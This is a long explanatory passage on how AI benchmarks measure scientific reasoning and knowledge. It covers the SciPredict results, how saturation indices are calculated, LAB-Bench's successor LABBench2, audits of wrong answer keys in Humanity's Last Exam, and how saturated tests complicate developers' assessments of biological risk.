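The most direct design describes an experiment and asks the model what happened, without giving it any data from which to calculate the result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 such questions, written from papers published after 31 March 2025. Half are about biology, a quarter about chemistry and a quarter about physics. Some are multiple-choice, some ask for a prediction in words, and the rest ask for a number, which must fall within a range set by experts. The researchers tested 15 models with web search off and recruited a separate group of human experts, about three-quarters of whom had doctorates.

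The models scored 14–26% and the experts about 20%. Sehwag and colleagues also give results by field:

| | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.1% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 19.0% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Human experts | 23.2% | 8.8% | 26.0% | About 20% |

A score of 20% on 405 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so even the best model's lead over the experts could be due to chance. The experts may also have been less well matched to the questions than the researchers intended, since the specialisms listed for particle physics include zoology. Forty per cent of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options. If each has one correct option, guessing at random on those alone would give an overall score of 10–13%, close to the weakest model's 14%.

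The format of a question can change who appears better at prediction. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models beat experts at choosing between two versions of a recent paper's abstract. Recognising a plausible result is easier than producing one. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell for almost every family of models.

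The experts were much better than the models at judging when a prediction could be trusted. Both groups rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts averaged only 20% overall, so at most about a fifth of their answers were on the questions they rated most feasible.

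The models did better on questions the experts had rated as feasible. This suggests that the experts could recognise which results follow from established principles. The feasible questions are the best for testing reasoning. Failure on the others is weaker evidence of poor reasoning, because even a careful reasoner may have no way to derive the result.

Sehwag and colleagues also gave models facts, in background notes that experts wrote for each question, mostly from earlier studies that the source paper cited. The notes raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, much less than the gain in KRUX, probably because background facts rarely settle the outcome of a new experiment. Each model's knowledge already included more than 70% of the supplied facts, but nearly all the models did worse when the researchers removed those facts from the notes. A gain from supplied facts therefore doesn't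 prove that a model lacked them. When the models wrote their own notes, most became less accurate, so they seem to have been poor at choosing useful facts.

SciPredict relies on its papers being newer than the models' training data. This is no longer true for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose training cutoff is in April 2026. The questions and answers are also public.

### The ORV5 question under each design

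The sorting method would probably label the ORV5 question as knowledge, because it is short and asks for one fact. That label would be wrong for a model that has never seen the paper and infers the result from a related gene. The other four designs would use the question like this:

| Design | What the tester does | What the result could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the facts | Tells the model that a close relative of ORV5 makes a protein that takes cilia apart | If a wrong answer becomes right, the model can use the fact but had not recalled it or seen that it was relevant |
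| Change the field | Adds a question about bone in animals that lack the cells that break bone down | If the model gets only the bone question right, it can follow the logic but probably lacks the facts about cilia |
| Reveal in stages | First asks only what ORV5 does in kidney cells, then mentions cilia, then describes the experiment | If the model needs the later details, they supplied something it could not recall or infer without them |
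| Predict the outcome | Describes the whole experiment and asks for the change in length | If the paper is new to the model, a correct answer shows that it can infer or guess the result |

A single question can't establish much, since a model has a good chance of guessing "longer". Asking how much longer would make a lucky guess less likely.

If the ORV5 paper was in a model's training data, outcome prediction and revealing the paper in stages no longer measure reasoning, but revealing it in stages can help detect memorization. If the model outputs "the cilia become twice as long" when asked only what ORV5 does, the finding was probably in its training data. *ProjectionBench* would give that answer a high score for innovation.

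Supplying facts is still a partial test. If the model answers correctly only after it is given the fact about the related gene, it may have reasoned from that fact, or the fact may have triggered recall of the paper. To distinguish these, the tester can change the fact. If the prompt states that, in an imaginary species, ORV5's protein builds cilia instead of taking them apart, the model should predict that the knockout makes them shorter. A model that still answers "twice as long" is probably repeating the paper.

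Changing the field is the most reliable approach, provided that the partner question is new. The bone question above is not new, because textbooks describe what happens when bone-dissolving cells are missing. A tester could instead invent a structure and the protein that dismantles it, state the relevant facts and ask what happens without the protein. No paper contains the answer, so the model has to work it out or guess. However, such a question tests only whether the model can use the facts it is given, not whether it can identify which facts apply, as an expert must.

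## When scores stop telling the best models apart

Even a benchmark that has no leaks and tests only reasoning could be useless for choosing between two models that both score 95%. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covered 1,688 benchmarks for image and language systems and found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation.

### What saturation is, and what it isn't

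*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores differ by no more than chance would produce and are close to the highest the test allows. If the scores are that close together but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

SciPredict, the test of predicting experimental results, appears to have stagnated. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored so close together that the differences could be due to chance, and all three scored far below the maximum. Stagnation can end when a better kind of model appears. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example in their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

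Some stagnation may come from the questions rather than the models. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the correct output *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the part of that uncertainty that the input *X* removes. Suppose the four options of the ORV5 question are equally likely at first, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the wording of the question rules out two of them. It has removed 1 bit, so the ceiling is 0.5. Adding the source paper to the input raises the ceiling to 1. If the question itself is ambiguous, no document will help.

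Majumdar sorted benchmarks by type and found that the top scores on the saturated mathematics tests were all nearly perfect. On two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, the best models had similar scores, well below 100%. Majumdar attributes this to ambiguity, though wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

Models can match human experts on a benchmark before it stops telling the best models apart. In SciPredict, the models roughly matched the human experts with most of the scale still unused. Specialists scored 65% on GPQA. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's hardest questions, the five best models on the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used scored 83–88%, so the test kept measuring progress well past the human level.

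Contamination can hasten saturation by pushing every model's score towards the maximum. But if only one developer trained its models on the questions, contamination spreads the scores out and makes the benchmark look more informative than it is. A test can also saturate without contamination, because the models have learned the subject.

### An index of crowding at the top

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1:

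*S* = exp(−*R*²), with *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE

and

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)]/*n*^*α*)

*s*₁ is the best model's score and *s*₅ is the fifth-best model's, both as fractions. SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. *R* is the gap between the two scores in units of SE. *n* is the number of questions, and *α* is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much *n* counts. The default is 0.5, which replaces *n* with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had almost no uncertainty.

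An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7–0.9 as high, 0.3–0.7 as moderate, 0.01–0.3 as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

Take a test the size of LitQA3, with 168 items, on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%:

1. The two variance terms are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204, which add up to 0.2104.
2. The square root of 168 is about 13, so SE = √(0.2104/13) ≈ 0.127.
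3. *R* = 0.04/0.127 ≈ 0.31, and *S* = exp(−0.31²) ≈ 0.91.

That is very high saturation. If all 168 items count (*α* = 1) and the scores stay the same, SE falls to 0.035, *R* rises to 1.13 and *S* drops to 0.28, which is low saturation.

The same thing happens with real leaderboards:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with the discount | Index with the full count |
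|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| LiveBench (general, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues report the discounted figures for Math-500, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and the rest are calculated from their formula and data. They list 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which is more than all of GPQA contains. Using that number, the discounted index would be 0.80, which is still high.

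### Which count is right?

Neither setting works for every test. With the full count, the index underestimates saturation because it compares the best of five models with the worst, and chance alone produces some gap between them. If five models each had a true accuracy of 88% on a 168-item test and made their mistakes independently, the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 6 points on average. The 4-point gap in the example is smaller. Yet with the full count, the index would usually rate the test as having low or very low saturation even if all five models were equally good. With the discount, the typical gap between such models gives an index of about 0.81, which is sensible.

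The discount is too steep for large tests. It treats the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam as only 50. An 11-point gap on that exam then has an *R* of 1.23, below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues give as the usual requirement for telling two models apart with 95% confidence. With all 2,500 questions, *R* is about 8.7, so the gap is not due to chance.

The index also does not measure the second half of the definition, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, and every benchmark meets that condition automatically. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. The level of the scores affects the index only through SE, and in the wrong direction. Scores of 52% and 48% on the 168-item test would give an index of 0.96, higher than the 0.91 for scores of 90% and 86%, because chance variation is greatest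 near 50%. A high index therefore means that the top models have similar scores, and the scores themselves are needed to tell whether the test is saturated or stagnated.

Anyone with the models' individual answers can do better than the index by comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A gets 151 of the 168 items right and model B gets 144. Chance could easily explain the difference between these scores when they are compared as two separate percentages. But if A got eight items right that B missed, and B got only one right that A missed, equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 4% of the time. If the split were 30 to 23 instead, it would be very weak evidence of a real difference. Leaderboards that publish only percentages omit this information. Without it, a test would need about 1,030 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between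 90% and 86%.

### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from reports that large AI developers published between 2022 and late 2025. Twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. These totals depend on the index's settings. When the index used the full count instead of the discount, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking by saturation changed little.

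The researchers also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, to see which went with saturation:

| Property | Finding | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five years old | The trend was not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated | The number of questions is part of the index |
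| Who wrote the questions | Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age | Experts may simply write harder questions |
| Multiple choice or free text | No meaningful difference | Other differences between the tests could hide an effect |
| Public or private questions | No meaningful difference | Only four tests were private |

In a joint analysis of these and other properties, age and size were the most consistent predictors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls the age trend suggestive rather than evidence of a law of benchmark ageing. The result for size arises partly because the index itself depends on the number of items. If the test in the worked example had 2,500 items instead of 168 and the scores stayed at 90% and 86%, the discounted index would fall from 0.91 to 0.68 without any change in the models. A larger test does separate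 models better, so the practical advice still holds, but the correlation is not independent evidence for it.

The finding about private questions has attracted attention because it contradicts a common belief, but it is also the weakest finding. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, four private ones would all be unsaturated by chance about 7% of the time, so even that result would not have been convincing.

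Keeping questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but it does not make them harder. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, has a public and a private part, and 47 model configurations ranked almost identically on both (a correlation of about 0.97). If the two parts are equally difficult, they should also saturate at about the same time.

Only a few of the 60 benchmarks cover biology, medicine or chemistry, including MedQA, GPQA and part of Humanity's Last Exam. The 60 do not include LitQA, PubMedQA or ChemBench, so how well the results apply to questions written from papers is a matter of judgement.

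### Differences that a tied score hides

Two models with the same score can still differ in ability. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, attributes much of the saturation in programming and data-analysis tests to pass/fail marking. In one programming contest, the top ten systems had different contest scores but tied when Hu graded them only on whether they beat the median human. In another test, models with the same pass/fail score differed more than tenfold in a quantity that the score left out.

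Some biology questions could be marked more finely in the same way. If the true answer to the ORV5 question is that cilia grow to 2.0 times their normal length, a pass/fail marker that accepts "longer" gives the same credit to answers of 1.1, 2.0 and 10 times. Marking by distance from the measured value would separate those answers, but it would not help with a question that asks for a gene's name.

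*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to distinguish models using questions that had become too easy. It took items that the three strongest reference models had all answered correctly at the first attempt, and compared models' responses in pairs instead of marking them right or wrong. For 16 newer models, the comparisons predicted capability with about a fifth of the baseline method's squared error, averaged over science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. Under a much stricter definition of an easy item, the error was about two-thirds of the baseline's. The method is probably least useful for short factual items like those in LitQA3, because a one-word answer gives a judge less to compare than a full explanation does.

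*EvalSafetyGap* notes that a saturated benchmark is still useful as a coarse filter. A new model that scores 60% where the others score 95% is clearly behind.

### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

Within two years of LAB-Bench's release, Laurent and colleagues reported that AI systems were close to the maximum score or ahead of the human participants on several of its parts. AI scores had passed the human level on the cloning scenarios, which were among the hardest tasks at first. Experts wrote those scenarios, so expert authorship does not guarantee that a task will stay difficult for AI systems. Other parts, such as the database questions, were less saturated.

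LABBench2 replaced LAB-Bench. When Laurent and colleagues compared the two on the task types they share, every model scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2. The models were the same, so the drop reflects the difference between the tests. Laurent and colleagues attribute it to free-text answers and more realistic tasks, but they changed several things at once and did not measure the effect of each.

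LAB-Bench questions were multiple choice, while most LABBench2 questions are not. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% and guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer would lose about 7 points if the options were removed. If it could usually rule out two options before guessing, it would lose about 20. The change in format alone could therefore explain anywhere from a small part of the drop to most of it, depending on how well the model can rule out wrong options.

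LAB-Bench showed models the figure or table that a question was about, while LABBench2 by default makes them find the paper first. Models scored lower on the versions of those questions that required retrieval. They also did very poorly when they had to fetch a DNA or protein sequence from a database, but about equally well whether they received it in the prompt or as a file. Retrieval cannot fully explain the lower scores on LABBench2, because scores also fell on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, where the task supplies the protocol.

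The new protocols are longer and more complex, and the database questions are designed to cover more obscure entries. Using new questions also removes any advantage a model had from memorising the old ones, most of which had been public since 2024.

Three fairly cheap experiments would help separate these causes. Testers could run the old questions without their answer options, which would isolate the effect of the format. They could compare scores on LitQA3's reworded LitQA2 questions with scores on its new ones, since both now require free-text answers and a search. They could also compare the models' scores on the public part of LAB-Bench with those on the 20% that FutureHouse held back, which would indicate how much memorisation had helped.

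LABBench2's lower scores leave more room for improvement, but parts of it may have too few questions to distinguish the leading models, even when their scores are well below the maximum. It has only 14 cloning tasks. With scores near 50%, two models would have to differ by about 37 points, or five tasks, before chance became an unlikely explanation. On the 86 database questions, they would have to differ by about 15 points.

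Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sees a general way to avoid saturation. The classic benchmark consists of text-only questions that are quick to answer, easy to grade and better answered by human experts than by models. Relaxing any one of these restrictions allows tests that are far from saturated, but they take more time and money to make. LABBench2 includes figures as well as text, and its cloning tasks are harder to grade because a program must check each complete plan by simulation.

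### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 53.0% with tools. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools. The top score had risen 66 points in 22 months, an average of three points a month.

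The rise is somewhat exaggerated at both ends. Phan and colleagues had discarded questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which lowered the first scores. The latest score was achieved with web search and other tools, which made it higher than it would have been without them. Leaks found during web searches probably explain little of the rise, because they affected few questions in Han and colleagues' tests. It is harder to say how much the models gained from training on the questions, most of which are public.

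Most of the improvement is probably real, and the exam is not yet saturated. With 2,500 questions, it can still distinguish two models scoring around 74% if they differ by about 2.5 points. But an audit left only 149 sound questions in biology and chemistry, and on those, two models at scores near that level would need to differ by about 10 points. Some answer keys are also wrong, so the highest meaningful score is below 100% and models have less than 26 points left to gain.

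### Judging whether a model could help cause biological harm

Before releasing a model, large developers use benchmarks and other evidence to assess whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. For o1's system card in December 2024, OpenAI turned LAB-Bench's protocol questions into free-text ones and used them to assess biological risk. Developers also use virology and protocol tests made for this purpose.

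Contamination can make a model look more dangerous than it is in such assessments, because the model may recite the answer to a protocol question without being able to solve a new problem. A low score is more trustworthy, since memorisation would only have raised it, but a saturated benchmark no longer produces low scores. If every recent model gets 95%, evaluators can't use the test to argue that the newest one lacks a dangerous ability, or to tell whether it is slightly or vastly more capable than the last.

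A developer can use a benchmark to argue that a model is safe only if the model fails the test and a dangerous model would pass it. The developer needs evidence for both claims. A model might fail because the questions are faulty, or because they require obscure facts that someone making a weapon would not need.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September 2026. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, had reached the lower threshold but not the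 higher one.

The same card describes an evaluation of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of concern, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but a developer must still decide whether to treat the model as above or below the threshold. Treating it as below would give developers a reason to keep using saturated tests.

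The evidence on biology has also been unclear at times. Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to develop such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts on models from before and after that date may not be comparable.

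In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. That doubt is justified where the tests are saturated, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly can't score much higher.

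Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful in benchmarks whose validity is already in doubt, because it gives regulators false confidence that a question about a model's abilities has been settled. They add that regulators who rely on fixed lists of benchmarks often can't update the lists as fast as the benchmarks saturate.

A more direct approach is to test whether access to a model helps people succeed at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. By late 2025, models were already matching or beating human participants on parts of LAB-Bench, so good scores on written questions evidently did not lead to a large benefit in the laboratory. Contamination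 may have inflated some of those scores, but a simpler explanation is that a novice can receive a correct answer and still make mistakes when carrying out the experiment.

The trial offers limited reassurance about current models. A study of 153 people can miss a moderate benefit, and the models it tested were more than a year old by the end of 2026. Trials like this take months, whereas a developer can run a benchmark on a new model in a day. When developers are about to release a model, they therefore tend to have only benchmark scores for it, which are hard to interpret. The sounder results from trials tend to cover models that they have already replaced.

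## Wrong and disputed answer keys

If some of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, models lose points for correct answers, and even a perfect model scores below 100%. Wrong keys are more likely when questions come from new papers, because other scientists have had little time to check the findings.

### The price of recency

The items safest from memorisation tend to have the least certain keys. Suppose an expert writes the ORV5 question in July, a month after the paper appears. A model with a January cutoff is unlikely to remember the result, but no other laboratory has repeated the experiment. Two years later, other groups may have confirmed that the cilia double in length, found that this happens in only one strain of mouse, or seen no change at all. The correct answer will be much clearer by then, but most new models will have had the chance to train on the paper.

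LABBench2 required the people writing its literature questions to make sure that no other source contradicted the answer. A lack of contradiction is some evidence that a ten-year-old finding is true, but very little evidence that a month-old one is.

Benchmark makers add to the problem when they look for results that a model can't guess, because surprising findings are more often false. Imagine a field whose experiments detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report 5% of effects that don't exist. If half of the effects that scientists test for are real, the share of positive results that are true is

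(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

If only one in ten is real, the share falls to 64%. Selective publication would lower both figures, and repeating the experiment before publication would raise them.

Whether a false finding makes the key wrong depends on what the question asks. If it asks what the ORV5 paper reported, "twice as long" remains correct even if later experiments refute it, and the question can still test retrieval. If it asks what losing ORV5 does to cilia, the same refutation makes the key wrong, and a model that reasons its way to the true answer is marked incorrect.

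### FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Keys can also be wrong because the question writer misread the evidence or asked something ambiguous. In 2025, FutureHouse, the non-profit behind LAB-Bench, looked for such errors in the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It compared each answer and the writer's explanation with the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

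FutureHouse describes the ±3.7 points as a 95% confidence interval, but a simple random sample would need about 580 questions to get a margin that small. With about 150 questions, 3.7 points would be one standard error and the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 36%, so the estimate may be less precise than reported.

One disputed question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists don't consider it noble, and that published tables of terrestrial gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable once opened in a sterile environment. The answer in the key is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard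 as applying that limit to vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used immediately.

FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers selected questions. Writers had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, which rewarded trick questions. Reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also paid the public to report errors after release, but the errors found in the audit remained when that programme ended in March 2025.

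Selecting questions that models fail would increase the share of wrong keys even if no writer intended a trick. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so nearly all questions with wrong keys pass the filter. Phan and colleagues received more than 70,000 submissions, and about 13,000 passed. If 5% of the submissions (3,500) had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 27% of the questions sent to human review. Reviewers would have to catch most of them, and five minutes may not be enough to check an obscure question.

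### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the keys in the public exam and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. They argued that this is normal for difficult expert benchmarks, and that physicians also often disagree about complex health questions. They added that the figure for the subset would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to the one FutureHouse had used.

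The choice of rule matters because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose three reviewers check each question, and each wrongly rejects 5% of sound keys. Flagging a question after one objection would flag 14% of the sound keys, while requiring two objections would flag fewer than 1%. But if each reviewer notices only 60% of the wrong keys, the two-objection rule would miss about 35% of them, and the one-objection rule about 6%. FutureHouse's figure could therefore be too high and the organisers' too low. The two groups of questions also differed, since only the organisers' subset is described as including health.

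FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a subset validated by both human experts and its own AI research tools. These are the 149 questions on which Wang and colleagues found three explicit answer leaks. The subset should have far fewer wrong keys than the full set, but it may favour questions that an AI system can confirm by searching the literature. A high score on it may therefore overstate how well such systems, including FutureHouse's own, would do on equally sound questions that are harder to look up.

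### The highest score an honest model can get

If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, a model's expected score is

score = (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *b*

where *a* is its accuracy on questions with sound keys, and *b* is how often its answer matches the key when the key is wrong. A model that always gives the right answer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. With 29% of the keys wrong, it would score 71%. The other estimates give higher ceilings:

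| Estimate | Share of keys wrong, if every disputed key is wrong | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, text-only biology and chemistry | 29% | 71% |
| Phan and colleagues, biology, chemistry and health, one dissenter enough | 25% | 75% |
| Phan and colleagues, same subset, their own rule | 18% | 82% |
| Phan and colleagues, whole public exam | 15.4% | 84.6% |

To score 80% on a set of questions where 29% of the answer keys are wrong, a model would need to match at least 31% of the wrong keys, even if it answered every other question correctly. If it answered 90% of the other questions correctly, it would need to match 56% of the wrong keys.

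A model might match a wrong key because it had learned the key in training or found it online. It might also make the same mistake as the question writer. FutureHouse found that AI research tools often gave the one-hour answer to the ampoule question, and traced the confusion to a misleading slide in a presentation on a pharmacy regulator's website. FutureHouse suspected that the question writer had relied on the same slide. A model could also guess what the writer had in mind, or pick the wrong option by chance in a multiple-choice question.

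The 71% ceiling depends mainly on the assumption that every key in conflict with published evidence is wrong. A single contrary paper doesn't establish that, because the paper may be wrong or the two results may come from different conditions. If only half of the keys FutureHouse disputed were wrong, the ceiling would be about 85%. The calculation also assumes that the remaining keys are right, that each question has only one correct answer, and that the grader follows the key strictly. Undetected errors in the remaining keys would lower the ceiling, and a lenient grader would raise it.

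Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% with tools is a score for the whole exam, so it does not exceed the 71% ceiling, which applies only to the biology and chemistry questions. The best score on the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain is 54.8%, well below every ceiling in the table. Testers would need separate scores for biology and chemistry to use the ceiling as a warning sign.

A model's matches with answer keys known to be wrong are better evidence of contamination than its overall score. An auditor can ask those questions closed-book and count how often the model gives the key's wrong answer. The best questions for this have unusual errors in their keys, such as an arithmetic slip that no textbook repeats. A model that reproduces several of these errors has probably seen the keys.

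Wrong keys also make it harder to tell models apart. If two models are truly 90% and 80% accurate, and neither matches a wrong key, their scores on a test with 29% wrong keys will be about 64% and 57%, a gap of 7 points instead of 10. Testers who compare the two percentages would need nearly four times as many questions to detect the gap with the same confidence. If they compare the models question by question, they need only about 1.4 times as many, because both models are marked wrong on the wrongly keyed questions and those results cancel out.

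### From Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond

In September 2026, Phan and colleagues announced a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that they had spent a year cleaning with internal checks and feedback from outside experts. They intended it for use once leading models reached the "noise ceiling" of the original. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their unpublished stock. Corrected keys should raise scores and harder questions should lower them, so a model's score on the new version doesn't show how many keys were wrong.

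HLE-Diamond, a further revision with 1,000 questions, followed in October. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, immediately substituted it for the original exam in its overall index. According to Artificial Analysis, the makers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities, and divided them equally between reasoning and knowledge. The company gives models no tools on this test, and models that can't process images must answer the 272 questions with images from the text alone.

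Artificial Analysis cautions that HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable with its scores on the original exam, for which it used only the 2,158 text questions. A model could score higher on HLE-Diamond because the answer keys are better or because the set of questions is different.

A fairer comparison tests the same models on the original and corrected versions of each question. When another group corrected faulty questions and keys throughout the original exam, eight leading models gained 7–10 points on average. On the questions with faulty wording or keys, they gained 30–40 points. Some of that gain may come from clearer wording that made the questions easier, rather than from corrected keys. The group left 689 of the 2,500 questions marked as uncertain, which suggests that many disputes are hard to settle even with expert help.

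An independent audit could measure how many wrong keys remain in HLE-Diamond. If the true error rate were about 5%, experts would need to check about 170 randomly chosen questions to estimate it to within 3 percentage points.

### Keys that include the strength of the evidence

A key can also record how certain its answer is. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, describe a set of 179 clinical questions made this way. Redpine is a Swedish company that sells AI systems access to scientific papers. The questions cover cardiology, neuroimmunology, sepsis and immunology, and the company produced them as follows:

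1. Claude Opus 5 writes a question from one paper, without seeing the results, so that it reads like something a clinician would ask.
2. The model writes a key with two to four claims that a good answer must make, each tied to a quotation from the paper. A claim about cause and effect requires a randomised comparison.
3. It compares the finding with passages from other papers and classes it as corroborated, uncontested or conflicting. The class determines how firmly the key may state the finding.
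4. Automatic checks confirm the quotations and look for overstated claims.
5. An expert in the field reviews the question, the key and the evidence.

One question asks how frailty relates to stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat and a type of heart failure. To match the key, an answer must say that frailer patients have more strokes, that the risk rises with the degree of frailty, and that other risk factors may explain part of the link. An answer is marked wrong if it says that basing stroke prevention on frailty has been shown to help patients.

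Of the 180 questions the experts reviewed, 125 stayed the same, 40 adopted the expert's wording, 14 received an edited key and one was dropped. The 14 edits amount to about 8% of the keys, but this is not an error rate, because Redpine accepted a change only if three test answers from AI models kept roughly the same scores under the new key. For example, it refused edits that let an answer written without any documents score much better. This check protects the test's ability to measure retrieval, but a correct edit could fail it.

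"Uncontested" is also a weak label for a new finding. The ORV5 result would be uncontested a month after publication because nobody had tried to repeat it. A key for a new finding should therefore state how many independent groups have tested it and whether any disagreed.

Redpine was evaluating its own product. Claude Opus 5 covered 80.1% of the required claims with both Redpine's collection and web search, compared with 70.2% with web search alone. The company wrote every question from a paper in that collection and searched the same collection for evidence. The advantage was 14.6 points on questions from paywalled papers and 6.7 points on those from open-access papers. The product may well be useful for reading papers that web search can't reach, but the test provides little evidence about its value for questions whose answers lie outside the collection. Redpine released the questions,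 answer keys and model answers, so others can check them.

Experts can disagree about whether an answer satisfies even a detailed key. When three experts judged whether sample answers made the required claims, their agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Dorm and Vesterbacka had required at least 0.80 to use the experts' labels to approve their AI grader, so they did not declare the grader adequate.

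### Agreement, dates and retirement

The most direct remedy is to accept a finding only when independent sources agree. For the ORV5 question, that would mean waiting until a second laboratory had measured the cilia. A review that repeats the first paper's result doesn't count, because it contains no new evidence. However, waiting makes it more likely that the paper will enter models' training data. Requiring agreement also conflicts with the design of LitQA, whose questions must be answerable from only one source. The requirement suits tests of established knowledge better than tests of retrieval.

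Dating each key preserves more freshness. The ORV5 question could be limited to what published experiments had shown by July 2026, with "twice as long, in one study" as the key. Later findings would not make that key wrong. But a model with access to later findings would have to exclude them from its answer, and a correct answer would show only that the model could report the state of the evidence in July. A date also would not correct the key to the ampoule question if the writer misread the standard.

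Retiring items when the literature changes keeps the answers current, but someone has to keep reading the literature, and the changes make scores harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis cut its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated and published questions, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. When benchmark makers only delete items, they can recalculate old scores from stored answers, but when they rewrite a question, they must run the models again.

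Benchmark makers can also introduce bias through the items they choose to recheck. If they recheck only the questions that the best model got "wrong", they will correct the keys that lowered that model's score but miss the wrong keys that its answers happened to match. Its score will rise even if every correction is accurate. Makers can avoid this by reviewing a random sample without knowing how any model answered.

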